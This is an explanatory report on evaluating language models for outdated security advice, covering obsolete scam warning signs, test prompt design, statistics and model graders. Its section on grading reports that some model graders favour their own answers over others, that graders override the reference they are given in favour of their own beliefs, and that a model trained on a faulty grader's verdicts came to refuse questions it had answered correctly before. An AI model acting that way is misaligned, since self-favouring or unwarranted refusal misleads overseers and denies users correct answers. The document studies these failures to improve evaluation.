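People could once treat the browser padlock as a rough sign of honesty, because certificates cost money and took some effort to obtain, so most phishing sites didn't have one. Then free, automatic certificates became available, notably from the non-profit Let's Encrypt from 2015. The security company PhishLabs found padlocks on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and on 49% a year later, so the hit rate of a missing padlock fell from 75% to 51%. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon because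 nearly all phishing sites, it said, now used HTTPS.

Honest sites without encryption became rare over the same period, so a missing padlock differs from misspellings as a warning sign. Suppose that 3% of phishing sites and 1% of honest ones now lack a padlock. A missing padlock is then three times as common on phishing sites and remains a good reason not to type in a password. But the other 97% of phishing sites have a padlock, so the hit rate is only 3%. Evaluators need both measures, because they would keep the sign if they looked only at the ratio and drop it if they looked only at the hit rate. It makes sense to keep the advice "leave if the padlock is missing" and retire "it's safe if the padlock is there".

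Some current official text is easy to mistake for outdated advice. A banner on CISA's site explains that a lock "means you've safely connected to the .gov website". This is correct because, as the line above it explains, .gov addresses belong to official US government organisations. Without ".gov", the sentence would repeat the old misconception that a lock means a website is safe. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) observed language models repeating this misconception in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*.

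### Blinking, hands and other visual flaws

Infrequent blinking became a warning sign in 2018, when researchers at the University at Albany noticed that people in fake videos rarely blinked. The software had learned faces from photographs, few of which show people with their eyes closed, so the fault was easy to correct with better training material. Distorted hands became a well-known sign a few years later, when image generators often drew extra fingers.

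Recent experiments suggest that all such flaws together now give viewers only modest help. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults short silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half were real and half came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the real ones. If one clip in five were AI-generated, a clip that these viewers called AI would have about a 30% chance of being AI-generated, similar to the result for the misspelled message after the sign has weakened. A clip they called real would still have a 13% chance of being AI-generated.

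The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right, worse than guessing, after predicting they would get 59%. Xue and colleagues also found that people whose certainty exceeded their accuracy leaned slightly towards calling clips real. When these people believed a clip was real, they were more willing to share it with family or friends. The experiment cannot establish that overconfidence caused this, but we would expect this pattern if false reassurance affects what people do.

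How a video was generated strongly affects whether viewers recognize it as AI. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 viewers without professional experience in AI or video to judge 36 clips. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also flagged 36% of the real footage as AI, and 52% of the real nature footage, so a verdict of "AI" barely distinguished Veo 3 clips from real ones. The study used only six clips per method and a different tool for each, so the differences may reflect the tools more than the methods.

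In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, exactly half of the clips were AI-generated, and viewers called slightly under half of all the clips AI. These figures are weak support for the study's conclusion that viewers tend to assume a video is synthetic. Xue and colleagues found no overall bias in either direction.

People are better at spotting a different kind of fake. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested 195 participants aged 21 to 40 on clips, with sound, of public figures speaking. In the fakes, a real person's face had been swapped or manipulated. Participants caught 72% of the fakes and mistook 21% of the real clips for fakes. Those who ticked the face's appearance as a feature they had relied on judged 84% of the fakes correctly, compared with 48% for those who ticked production quality.

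The result suggests that flaws in faces can still reveal some manipulated videos, while how polished or shabby a video looks is a poor guide. But 84% is not the share of manipulated videos that facial flaws would reveal, because people who saw something odd in a face had a reason to tick that box, and those who didn't may have ticked another.

Official advice on visual warning signs is still mixed. In *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a public warning issued that December, the FBI tells people to look for distorted hands or feet, inaccurate shadows and unnatural movements, but concedes that AI content is "often difficult to identify". It repeated both the list and the concession in a July 2026 warning about criminals who pose as FBI staff. An evaluator therefore cannot call a model outdated merely for mentioning hands. But neither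 warning supports a model that tells a user a video is probably genuine because the hands look normal.

### Unnatural sound in cloned voices

Early synthetic speech often sounded flat or paused in odd places. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes work by language researchers who found that several audible features helped identify it, including pitch, pauses, breathing and the small bursts of air at the beginning and end of words.

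Voice cloning has the best measurement over time because Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with the same interface for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. The first game had 472 players and 13 speech systems, and the second had 1,768 players and 138 systems. Players heard one clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked and decided whether it was real.

Between 2021 and 2026, the hit rate barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. Anyone tracking only the hit rate would have concluded that listening still worked as well as before, although players had become considerably worse at recognising real speech. If one voice message in a hundred were a clone, a listener with the 2021 rates would wrongly flag about 37 genuine messages for each clone caught, and a listener with the 2026 rates would wrongly flag about 50.

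Müller and Choong attribute the change to growing distrust of recorded speech. That seems plausible, but some of the real recordings in the second game came from collections published after 2021, and they may simply have been harder to recognise. The hit rate was stable overall but differed between systems. Players caught 74.9% of fakes from older types of system but 65.4% of those from commercial services and the newest open systems, which a scammer would probably use. For commercial services alone, they caught 61.3%.

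Here are the rates from the video and voice experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goh, manipulated faces | 72% | 21% | 3.4 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated stills | 79% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 | 43% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Xue and colleagues, three generators | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7 |
| Müller and Choong, voices in 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 2.7 |
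| Müller and Choong, voices in 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2.0 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices in 2026 | 61.3% | 35.9% | 1.7 |

A scammer who clones a relative's voice also benefits when the victim recognises it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Knowing the speaker may not help. In an experiment reported in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), students who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone in 37% of cases.

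Practice helps a little at most. Players in the listening game, who learned the right answer after each clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, though some of that rise may be due to weaker players giving up sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling the voices apart. A frightened grandparent on a poor phone line hears the voice only once, so people probably do worse on real calls than in any of these experiments.

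### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Better advice tells people to confirm who is contacting them through a channel the sender does not control. Such checks work equally well against crude and perfect fakes, so they should remain useful as generators improve. But each has gaps, and a model that recommends one without mentioning them could give people a new false sense of security.

The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a known number. The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, advises people who get an emergency call from a relative to look up that relative's number and also ask another family member about the story. The user has to place the call because scammers can make an incoming call display any number. The number must also come from a trustworthy source, such as the back of a bank card or an old contact entry. In July, the FBI warned about a copy of its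 own complaints website and advised against clicking sponsored search results, so the instruction "look up the number online" is risky on its own.

Calling back fails if a thief has the relative's phone or has taken over the number. It also proves nothing if nobody answers, which is why the second family member matters. The scammer will also try to prevent the call. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the FTC warned in November that these callers often demand secrecy and immediate payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card.

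A family code word is useful when calling back is impossible. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case in which the caller claimed to be holding the daughter. In it, a marketing professor who studies voices recommends that every family agree on a code word, as does the FBI's December warning. The family has to choose the word in advance, remember it under stress and keep it off social media, where scammers collect pet names and home towns. Once someone has spoken it to a stranger, the family needs a new one. A caller can also invent a reason why the relative cannot speak, and a real grandchild will sometimes forget the word, so failing to give it does not prove that the call is a scam.

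Passkeys protect against fake login pages, a problem people once hoped the padlock would solve. When a user creates a passkey, the device makes a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key and the site checks the signature. The browser will only use a passkey on the domain it belongs to, so the user can't give it away to a convincing copy at a slightly different address. A one-time code protects less because a user can read it out to a caller, and the FBI lists requests for such codes among the impersonators' methods.

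But passkeys protect only the login. They cannot stop someone from sending money to a scammer or installing malicious software, which may then steal an open session. Many sites also keep a password or a text-message code as a fallback for people who lose their device, and an attacker can still phish it.

Detection software is another possible replacement, but like human listening it relies on traces in the fake, so it can also go out of date. Müller and Choong's detector scored 94.5% overall and 83.7% on voices from systems built like language models, and they warn that detectors often do poorly on unfamiliar systems.

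### Why an old sign may still be worth mentioning

Careless fakes still contain the old mistakes. The British consumer organisation Which? acknowledges in *How to spot an email scam* that scammers now produce emails with few errors, but tells readers to "still watch out" for errors. This limited advice is sound, because noticing an error takes no effort and, in the illustrative figures, a misspelled message is still riskier than an average one.

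Experiments also support the idea that visible flaws protect people. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 people a seven-minute lesson about viruses. Some saw a synthetic face, heard a synthetic voice, or both. The flaws in the fakes made the lesson slightly less credible. But in two companion experiments, adding a ghostly double image to the genuine recording also reduced its credibility, so a bad video connection could make an honest caller look suspicious.

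The objection to keeping old warning signs is that a person who checks the list and finds nothing wrong may stop there. That depends on how the advice is worded, which nobody tested in these experiments. Until someone does, the safest advice is to treat an error as a reason for suspicion but not its absence as a reason for trust, and to confirm any request for money or a password by another route. In the change list, this is the current advice, and the old advice is to trust a message or video because it has no visible faults.

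Instead of an effective date, the row should list the latest hit and false-alarm rates, the tools that produced the fakes and the date of the test. The publication date is not enough. Wegmann and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 but ran the experiments in 2023, and their synthetic face was only 256 pixels wide.

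## Putting the questions to a model

The evaluator turns a change list into a test by writing questions for each row. Wording, format and settings affect how often old advice appears in the answers, so two careful evaluators can get different rates from the same list and model.

### Three tasks for the same row

An outdated belief can show up when a model states advice, applies it to a particular case, or builds it into something other people will use. Here is one prompt for each of these, using the row on scheduled password changes.

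| Task | Prompt | Outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the advice | "How often should I change my email password?" | "Every 90 days" |
| Applying it | "My email password is 20 random characters and I've used it since 2022. I've had no warnings about it. Do I need to do anything?" | "Yes, it's four years old, so change it" |
| Building it in | "Write a password policy for our 30-person design firm" | A rule that passwords expire |

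Stating the advice is the easiest task to grade and probably the easiest to pass, because many pages that correct the old rule answer exactly this question. In the building task, the user doesn't mention expiry, but a model that follows a familiar template may add a 90-day rule that everyone at the firm then has to obey.

In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) ran an experiment similar to the building task. They gave models password rules in plain English and asked for the settings file that a Linux computer uses to enforce them. They collected five files per prompt and compared each, setting by setting, with one they had written by hand. Because the prompts spelled out the rules, the experiment measured how accurately the models translated them, and a prompt meant to expose old advice would have to let the model choose the rules itself.

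Vaidya and colleagues mention that if a policy leaves out the maximum age of a password, a model could write 90 days in one file and 180 in the next. They count this as inconsistency, but both numbers are outdated under NIST's current rule, so a model that wrote 90 every time would be consistent and still wrong. In their results, one old model, Bloom, returned only blank files and still scored well, because Linux fills in default values for missing settings and many of the defaults were correct. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how to score an omission. A policy that leaves out only expiry and is otherwise complete is current, but a blank file shouldn't count as a policy.

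The applying task is the most revealing one for warning signs. An evaluator can show the model the same fraudulent email twice, once with misspellings and once without, and ask "Is this message a scam?" If the model flags only the misspelled version, it is relying on the outdated sign, even if it gives up-to-date advice when asked how to recognise phishing. The set also needs honest emails, because otherwise a model that calls everything a scam would get full marks.

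### Multiple-choice and open questions

Multiple-choice items are easy to score because each one yields a definite answer that nobody has to interpret. An open question shows what a user would read, but the answer may run to several hundred words and never mention the advice being tested.

The question format makes a large difference to the score. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on questions about news published that day. As a check, they asked one day's questions both with five answer options and without any, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and about 70 to 71% without them.

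One explanation is that the options help the model. Earlier research summarised in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found that a model can succeed by picking the least wrong option without knowing the right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. Items about outdated advice seem especially prone to this, because the current advice tends to be the longer and more careful option ("only if there are signs that someone has it"). An evaluator can check for this by showing the model only the options. If it picks the current advice much more often than chance, the item needs rewriting.

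The evidence conflicts on whether the format changes which model scores best. The six chatbots kept the same order in both formats, but several models changed rank significantly in the *Answer Matching* experiments. Six models is a small sample, so it is safer to assume that the order can change.

Multiple choice also can't record a mixed answer, one that gives both the old and the current advice without saying which applies. The outdated-answer rate should therefore come from open questions. Multiple-choice versions of the same rows are still useful for diagnosis. A model that picks the current advice from a list but gives the old advice when asked openly has probably learned the correction without using it, as Llama 2 had in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

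### Where the questions come from

Official lists of frequently asked questions are a convenient source because each question comes with the authority's own answer. Prakash and colleagues used such lists in their test of security advice. But the model may have seen the same page in training, with the current answer directly below the question. NIST's list, for example, includes the question about password expiry. A model could reproduce NIST's answer and still give the old advice to someone who worded the question differently.

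Real users often leave out details, make typing errors and bury the question in a story. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, while *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) reworded posts from Reddit. Rewording protects the people who wrote the posts and makes it less likely that a model has memorised the text.

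Real questions have no answer key, however, and they don't cover a change list evenly. Thousands of people ask about hacked accounts, but questions about whether to confirm a login by comparing two codes may be hard to find. The collections are also skewed. WildChat gathered its conversations through a website for AI developers, so its users probably know more about technology than most people. A sensible compromise is to write one question per row in the official wording and several as real users would ask them, and to compare the results.

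### Leading questions

"Is it still true that I should change my password every month?" is a poor test question. It names the old advice and casts doubt on it, so the model only has to agree. It also resembles the headline of an article debunking the rule, so the model is likely to continue with the correction. Most people who need the correction wouldn't phrase the question this way, because they don't know the advice has changed.

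Kim and colleagues print two replies to a user who wrote that a site had HTTPS and must therefore be safe. Both replies began by calling this "a really common misconception". The model could correct the belief because the user had stated it. If someone with the same belief only asked "How do I check that an online shop is safe?", the model might list the HTTPS padlock as something to look for.

A question can also lead a model toward the outdated answer. "My 90 days are up, so help me think of a new email password" takes the old rule for granted. Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by adding false details to their news questions. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70% of the altered ones right, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. The result suggests that questions which assume the old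 rule will expose more faults than neutral ones, though models may be better at resisting a well-known security myth than an invented detail about yesterday's news.

All three wordings are useful if the evaluator reports their results separately. The neutral question measures the outdated-answer rate. The doubting question tests whether the model can give the correction at all, and the question that assumes the old rule tests whether the model gives it without being asked.

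### The closed-book test and the product as sold

A closed-book test measures what the model learned in training. Developers need the result to decide whether to retrain the model, and companies need it if they build a service on the model without search. A test of the product measures the advice a customer would currently get, which also depends on search, hidden instructions and the choice of model.

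The same model can give different answers in an app and through the API, the interface that programs use to query it directly. One reason is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers place ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which tells the model to replace an eating disorders helpline that closed in 2023 with a different one, because the old one "has been permanently disconnected". This instruction applies in the Claude apps but not when other software queries the model through the API. Opus 4.7 could therefore fail a closed-book test question about the helpline and pass the same question in the app, and both results would be correct.

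Switching off search in an app is not enough to make a test closed-book, because the system prompt can still contain information about events after the model's training data ended. Willison quotes such a notice from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. Evaluators also can't reconstruct the app's instructions from what the developer publishes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes the version for some chats with search turned off, but not the versions for other chats. Evaluators therefore have to use the API for closed-book tests and the product itself for product tests.

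| Setting | Closed-book test | Product test |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Off, with no documents supplied | As a new account has it |
| Date | The same date in every prompt, or none | Whatever the product supplies |
| System prompt | None, or a short one published with the results | The product's own |
| Reasoning effort | One fixed level | The default |
| Access | Exact model version and provider | App, plan and date of the test |
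| Language | One per set of results | The customers' own, with their country |

Search matters most for questions about recent changes. In the news experiment, chatbots answered 89 to 97% of the questions correctly with search and 51 to 61% without it. Search should matter much less for the password rule, since the correction is already in the training data. But search also introduces errors. Over 70% of the chatbots' mistakes came from finding nothing useful or finding the wrong page. If a product gives outdated advice, the evaluator can rerun the question on the same model with only the search setting changed, to check whether the advice came from a web page.

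The date matters because a model can't reliably work out how long ago its training ended without it. Anthropic supplies the date in its apps, and in the Opus 4.7 prompt it also instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if they were talking to someone on the current date. Suzgun and colleagues put the date in each question. Either approach is reasonable, but an evaluator who supplies the date for only some questions can't directly compare those results with the rest.

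Reasoning effort is the amount of working a model does before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that more effort generally improves performance. It recommends reporting the effort level, along with the model version, the provider, the prompts and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Its guidance is mainly about measuring what a model can do, and testers doing that may adjust prompts until they get the model's best performance. In a test for outdated advice, such tuning would hide bad answers that ordinary users get, because they don't tune their prompts.

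A user's plan can determine both which model answers and how much reasoning effort it uses. In August 2026, free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, with a single extra-thinking mode, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI has since started offering GPT-6 to paying customers, and its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the free default can change. A finding that "ChatGPT recommends monthly password changes" therefore means little without the plan and the date.

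The language of a question can change the result even when the model writes that language fluently. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% correct compared with 89 to 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Location also matters when translating a question, because someone asking in Spanish may live in Madrid, Lima or Texas, and the correct crisis line differs in each.

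Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, makes the answers vary less, but it also changes the behaviour under test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it for this reason. Suppose a model recommends password changes in three answers out of ten at the normal setting. At zero temperature it may give the more common answer nearly every time, and a fault that affects 30% of users would vanish from the results.

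### Control items

A model may get a changed item wrong because it is bad at security questions in general. Items whose advice has not changed help to rule this out. For example, "Can I use the same password for my bank and my email?" has had the same answer for decades. If a model does as badly on these items as on the changed ones, outdated advice is probably not the cause. These items also reveal the opposite fault, where a model trained on so many articles about security myths dismisses sound advice as a myth.

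Other controls should cover situations where the old advice still applies. Someone whose password has just been stolen must change it, and a shop preparing for a card-security audit needs to know about the 90-day option. If someone asks whether the padlock banner on a .gov site is right, the model should say yes. A model that replies only that a padlock proves nothing about a site's honesty has learned to repeat the correction without applying it to the question.

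Multiple-choice items need wrong options that have nothing to do with the old advice. Suppose each item offers the current advice, the old advice and two unrelated wrong answers, and a model gets 30 items wrong. If it were guessing, it would choose the old advice in about 10 of them. If it chose the old advice in 25, it is biased toward that advice. This works only if the unrelated options are about as plausible as the old advice. "Whenever you buy a new phone" would do for the password row, but "email it to your bank" would not, because the old advice would then be the only believable wrong answer and would account for most of the errors even without a bias.

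Control items should stay out of the outdated-answer rate. If a model gives old advice on 16 of 200 changed items, its rate is 8%. Adding 100 controls to the total would lower the rate to about 5%, even though the model had not improved.

### How many questions, and how many times

The 8% is an estimate, because another 200 items would have given a slightly different number. Miller gives the usual formula for its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of independent items. Here it is √(0.08 × 0.92/200), or about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 4% and 12%.

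The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues, and it fails completely when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If a model gave no old advice on 200 items, the margin would be zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would put the rate anywhere up to about 2%. For 16 old answers out of 200, it gives 5% to 13%, close to the simple formula. For 6 old answers on a list of 40 rows, a rate of 15%, it gives 7% to 29%, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

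Ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the rest of the subject. If each of the 200 questions is asked ten times, putting *n* = 2,000 into the formula therefore wrongly shrinks the margin to 1.2 points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of answers by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* measures how strongly answers to the same question agree. With ten runs and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 2,000 answers count as about 244 independent ones. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

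The repeated runs also measure consistency. A rate of 8% could mean that the model gives the old advice every time on 16 items and never on the other 184, or that it gives the old advice in two runs out of ten on 80 items. In the first case, a developer has 16 specific faults to fix. In the second, 40% of the list is affected, and an evaluator who asked each question only once would miss most of the affected items.

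Several wordings or translations of one row are not independent either. If 200 questions come from 40 rows with five wordings each, and the model treats all five alike, the effective sample size is 40 and the margin of error grows to about 8 points. Miller calculated standard errors for real tests with related questions, and in one test the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The number of rows should therefore appear next to the number of questions.

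Comparing two models takes fewer items if both answer the same ones. Suppose one model gives old advice on 16 of 200 items and another on 24. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the second model fails on the same 16 items plus 8 more. If we then calculate the margin from the differences on each item, as Miller recommends, it falls to under 3 points, and the first model is probably better.

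## Grading answers and spotting outdated advice

A test that puts 200 questions to five models ten times each produces 10,000 answers. People can't read that many carefully, so evaluators usually rely on a model grader, a language model that scores other models' answers against written criteria. This works only if the criteria are clear and the grader's own knowledge of the topic isn't outdated.

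### Five outcomes

The grader, a person or a model, compares each answer with one row of the change list and picks one of five outcomes. The outcomes below are for the question "How often should I change my email password?"

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The advice a competent current source would give | "Only if there are signs that someone has it" |
| Outdated | The old advice, given as current | "Every 90 days" |
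| Mixed | Old and current advice together, with nothing to show which applies | "Many experts now advise against regular changes. Aim for every 90 days" |
| Unrelated error | Wrong, but not the old advice | "After every login" |
| No answer | A refusal, or nothing on this point | "Use a password manager" |

Suppose someone asks how to keep an email account safe, and the model replies, "Use a password of at least 15 characters, include symbols, and change it every 90 days." No single outcome fits the whole reply, so the grader has to grade each row separately. The length is current because it matches NIST's minimum for an account protected only by a password. The 90-day change is outdated. NIST forbids services from requiring a mix of character types, but it doesn't forbid anyone from choosing one, so the row on symbols doesn't apply to this user. In a company's password policy, a rule requiring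 symbols would be outdated.

An answer is mixed only if it gives both old and current advice on the same point. The reply doesn't do this, though a grader who gave it one overall mark might call it mixed because most of it is fine. Adding "and immediately if someone steals it" would not make the reply mixed, because people who followed the old rule did that too.

Answers that mix old and current information are hard to grade, even with a definition. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested whether models with web search would notice that someone had died or left a post, and a researcher rechecked samples of the grader's verdicts. When the question touched on the change only indirectly, most of the answers the grader had accepted still mentioned the person, usually with a note about the update. These answers were the hardest to judge. One workable rule is to count an answer as current if it makes clear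 which advice to follow now, even if it also describes the old advice.

The evaluator should publish the rates of mixed answers and non-answers next to the outdated-answer rate, because a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing more often. For example, if a model gives the old advice in 16 of 200 answers and avoids the point in 40, its outdated-answer rate is 8% of all answers but 10% of those that address the point.

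### How much harm an outdated answer does

The harm from outdated answers ranges from a wasted afternoon to something that could kill someone. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a page by researchers who study security advice, suggests asking "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" Graders can use that question to build a simple severity scale.

| Level | What happens to the person | Outdated example |
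|---|---|---|
| 1. Needless effort | Loses time or money | Clears cookies every week for security |
| 2. False reassurance | Trusts something dangerous, or skips a protection that works | Enters card details because the site has a padlock |
| 3. Direct physical danger | May come to physical harm, or can't reach help in a crisis | Calls a helpline that has closed |

Models' answers on *HelpBench*, the test built from reworded Reddit posts, include failures at each level, although not all of them involve outdated advice. One model told a user who suspected malware to get rid of the device, an unnecessary and expensive step. Others recommended copying a file into an encrypted vault without mentioning that the original stays where it was, so the user would wrongly think it was protected. Most models explained how to remove spyware without warning that its sudden disappearance can provoke a violent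 partner.

Removing spyware is good advice for most people. The level therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the advice, so the grader needs to see the whole question. Reporting the number of answers at each level is also better than combining them into one score. Any weighting, such as counting one dangerous answer as ten needless ones, is arbitrary, and the total wouldn't show whether the model had sent anyone to a dead phone line.

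### Why a model grader can miss outdated advice

The main weakness of a model grader is that it was trained on much of the same text as the model it grades. If the evaluator only asks it whether "change your password every 90 days" is good advice, it may answer yes, and the evaluator will record the outdated advice as correct.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each of these graders overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake they shared, and underrated models that were more accurate. A grader whose own answers still follow the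 90-day rule could likewise mark down a model that gives the corrected advice.

Written criteria don't solve this problem if a model wrote them. In their study of real security questions from WildChat, Kim and colleagues had two models draft a checklist for each question, and Meiklejohn and colleagues based some of the criteria in *HelpBench* on a model's draft. If a draft contained "recommends changing the password regularly", even a careful grader would reward outdated answers over current ones on that point.

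People reviewed every list in both projects, and the *HelpBench* grader's scores on factual criteria closely matched the experts' scores. But this match only shows that the grader applies the criteria as the experts do. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that advice may become obsolete after the criteria are written, and they left out questions whose answers depended on a particular version of an app or operating system.

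### Dated criteria, current sources and blind checks

The grader shouldn't have to know what the current advice is. The evaluator can take it from the change list and write a criterion such as this one:

> As of 5 December 2026, the answer is outdated if it recommends changing a password on a schedule, unless the user has to meet a rule that demands one. The source is NIST, 2025 (text attached).

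Anyone who reuses the test can see from the date when to check the criterion again. The exception comes from the last column of the change list. With the attached text, the grader doesn't have to rely only on its training.

There is good evidence that giving graders a record of what has been replaced helps them spot outdated answers. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. When the graders also received the relevant line from a correct record of replacements, each caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup would have done as well, because the citations were document numbers. Advice comes in free text, so checking it requires a grader that can recognise the old rule in different words.

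But a grader may not follow the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to grade answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was random and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was plausible. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss but didn't remove it. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched the grader's existing beliefs, so the graders were probably relying on those beliefs rather than misunderstanding the task.

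The problem was worse for long-established facts than for fast-changing ones, which is a bad sign for rules that people repeated for 40 years. However, GPT-5 lost less than 3 percentage points in every test. The replacement references were also false. A current source is true, and its advice was probably in recent graders' training data, so these graders should be less likely to reject it, though the experiment didn't test this.

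An evaluator can change an answer's date to check whether a grader wrongly flags advice that was current at the time. For example, the grader should accept NIST's old eight-character minimum in an answer from 2024, when it was still current. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. It would have scored very well on a test that contained only outdated answers.

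The grader should also quote the sentence it objects to and name the row. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never because the standard was outdated. Counting every objection as a finding of outdated advice would have produced 19 false alarms.

Finally, people have to check a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts or which model wrote the answers. The sample should include both answers the grader flagged and answers it passed, because the grader will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same error as the model. For *BlindToChange*, a researcher labelled 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers for each type of question, using the same criteria as the grader. Two reviewers would be better, because their disagreements would show which criteria are unclear. Reviewers also need the change list, because experts can hold outdated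 beliefs, like the security professionals Hickford described.

### Why a second grader does not settle it

Model graders may also favour their own answers. In the WildChat study, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average score. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT 5.5, since Claude 4.7 also favoured GPT 5.5's answers. Gemini 3.1's high scores for its own answers are harder to explain by quality. Kim and colleagues averaged the three graders' scores, which reduces the effect of any bias a grader has towards its own answers but doesn't remove errors that all three share.

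Two graders that both learned the 90-day rule will agree that an answer recommending it is fine, so their agreement doesn't show that either is up to date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much independent evidence several graders provide when they choose the better of two answers. The calculation is the same as for repeated runs of a question, with graders in place of runs and *ρ* as the average correlation between their errors. Ten graders built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders.

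More accurate graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using a different type of grader may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of model made for scoring.

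Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a blind spot closer to the problem of outdated advice. They had small models from four laboratories grade factual answers without an answer key. In 76 to 88% of cases where one grader rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it. The graders were especially prone to reject answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist, and a majority vote of five had the same blind spot.

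This matters even more if a developer trains a model on the grader's verdicts. One grader rejected 11 of the 12 right answers about such capitals in the training set, and the model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of the similar questions it had previously answered correctly. A grader that scored the old security advice higher might pass it on to a model in the same way, though Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers.

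Hossain and colleagues found that strong commercial models and weaker open ones share few errors with each other, so a panel that mixes them provides more independent evidence. Such a panel could still fail on outdated advice, because the old rule is common enough for both kinds of model to have learned it. A small set of answers that people have labelled using the change list is a better check than any number of extra model graders.

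### Correcting the rate for grader errors

The labelled answers also make it possible to correct the published rate. Two figures describe the grader:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly outdated answers that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged.

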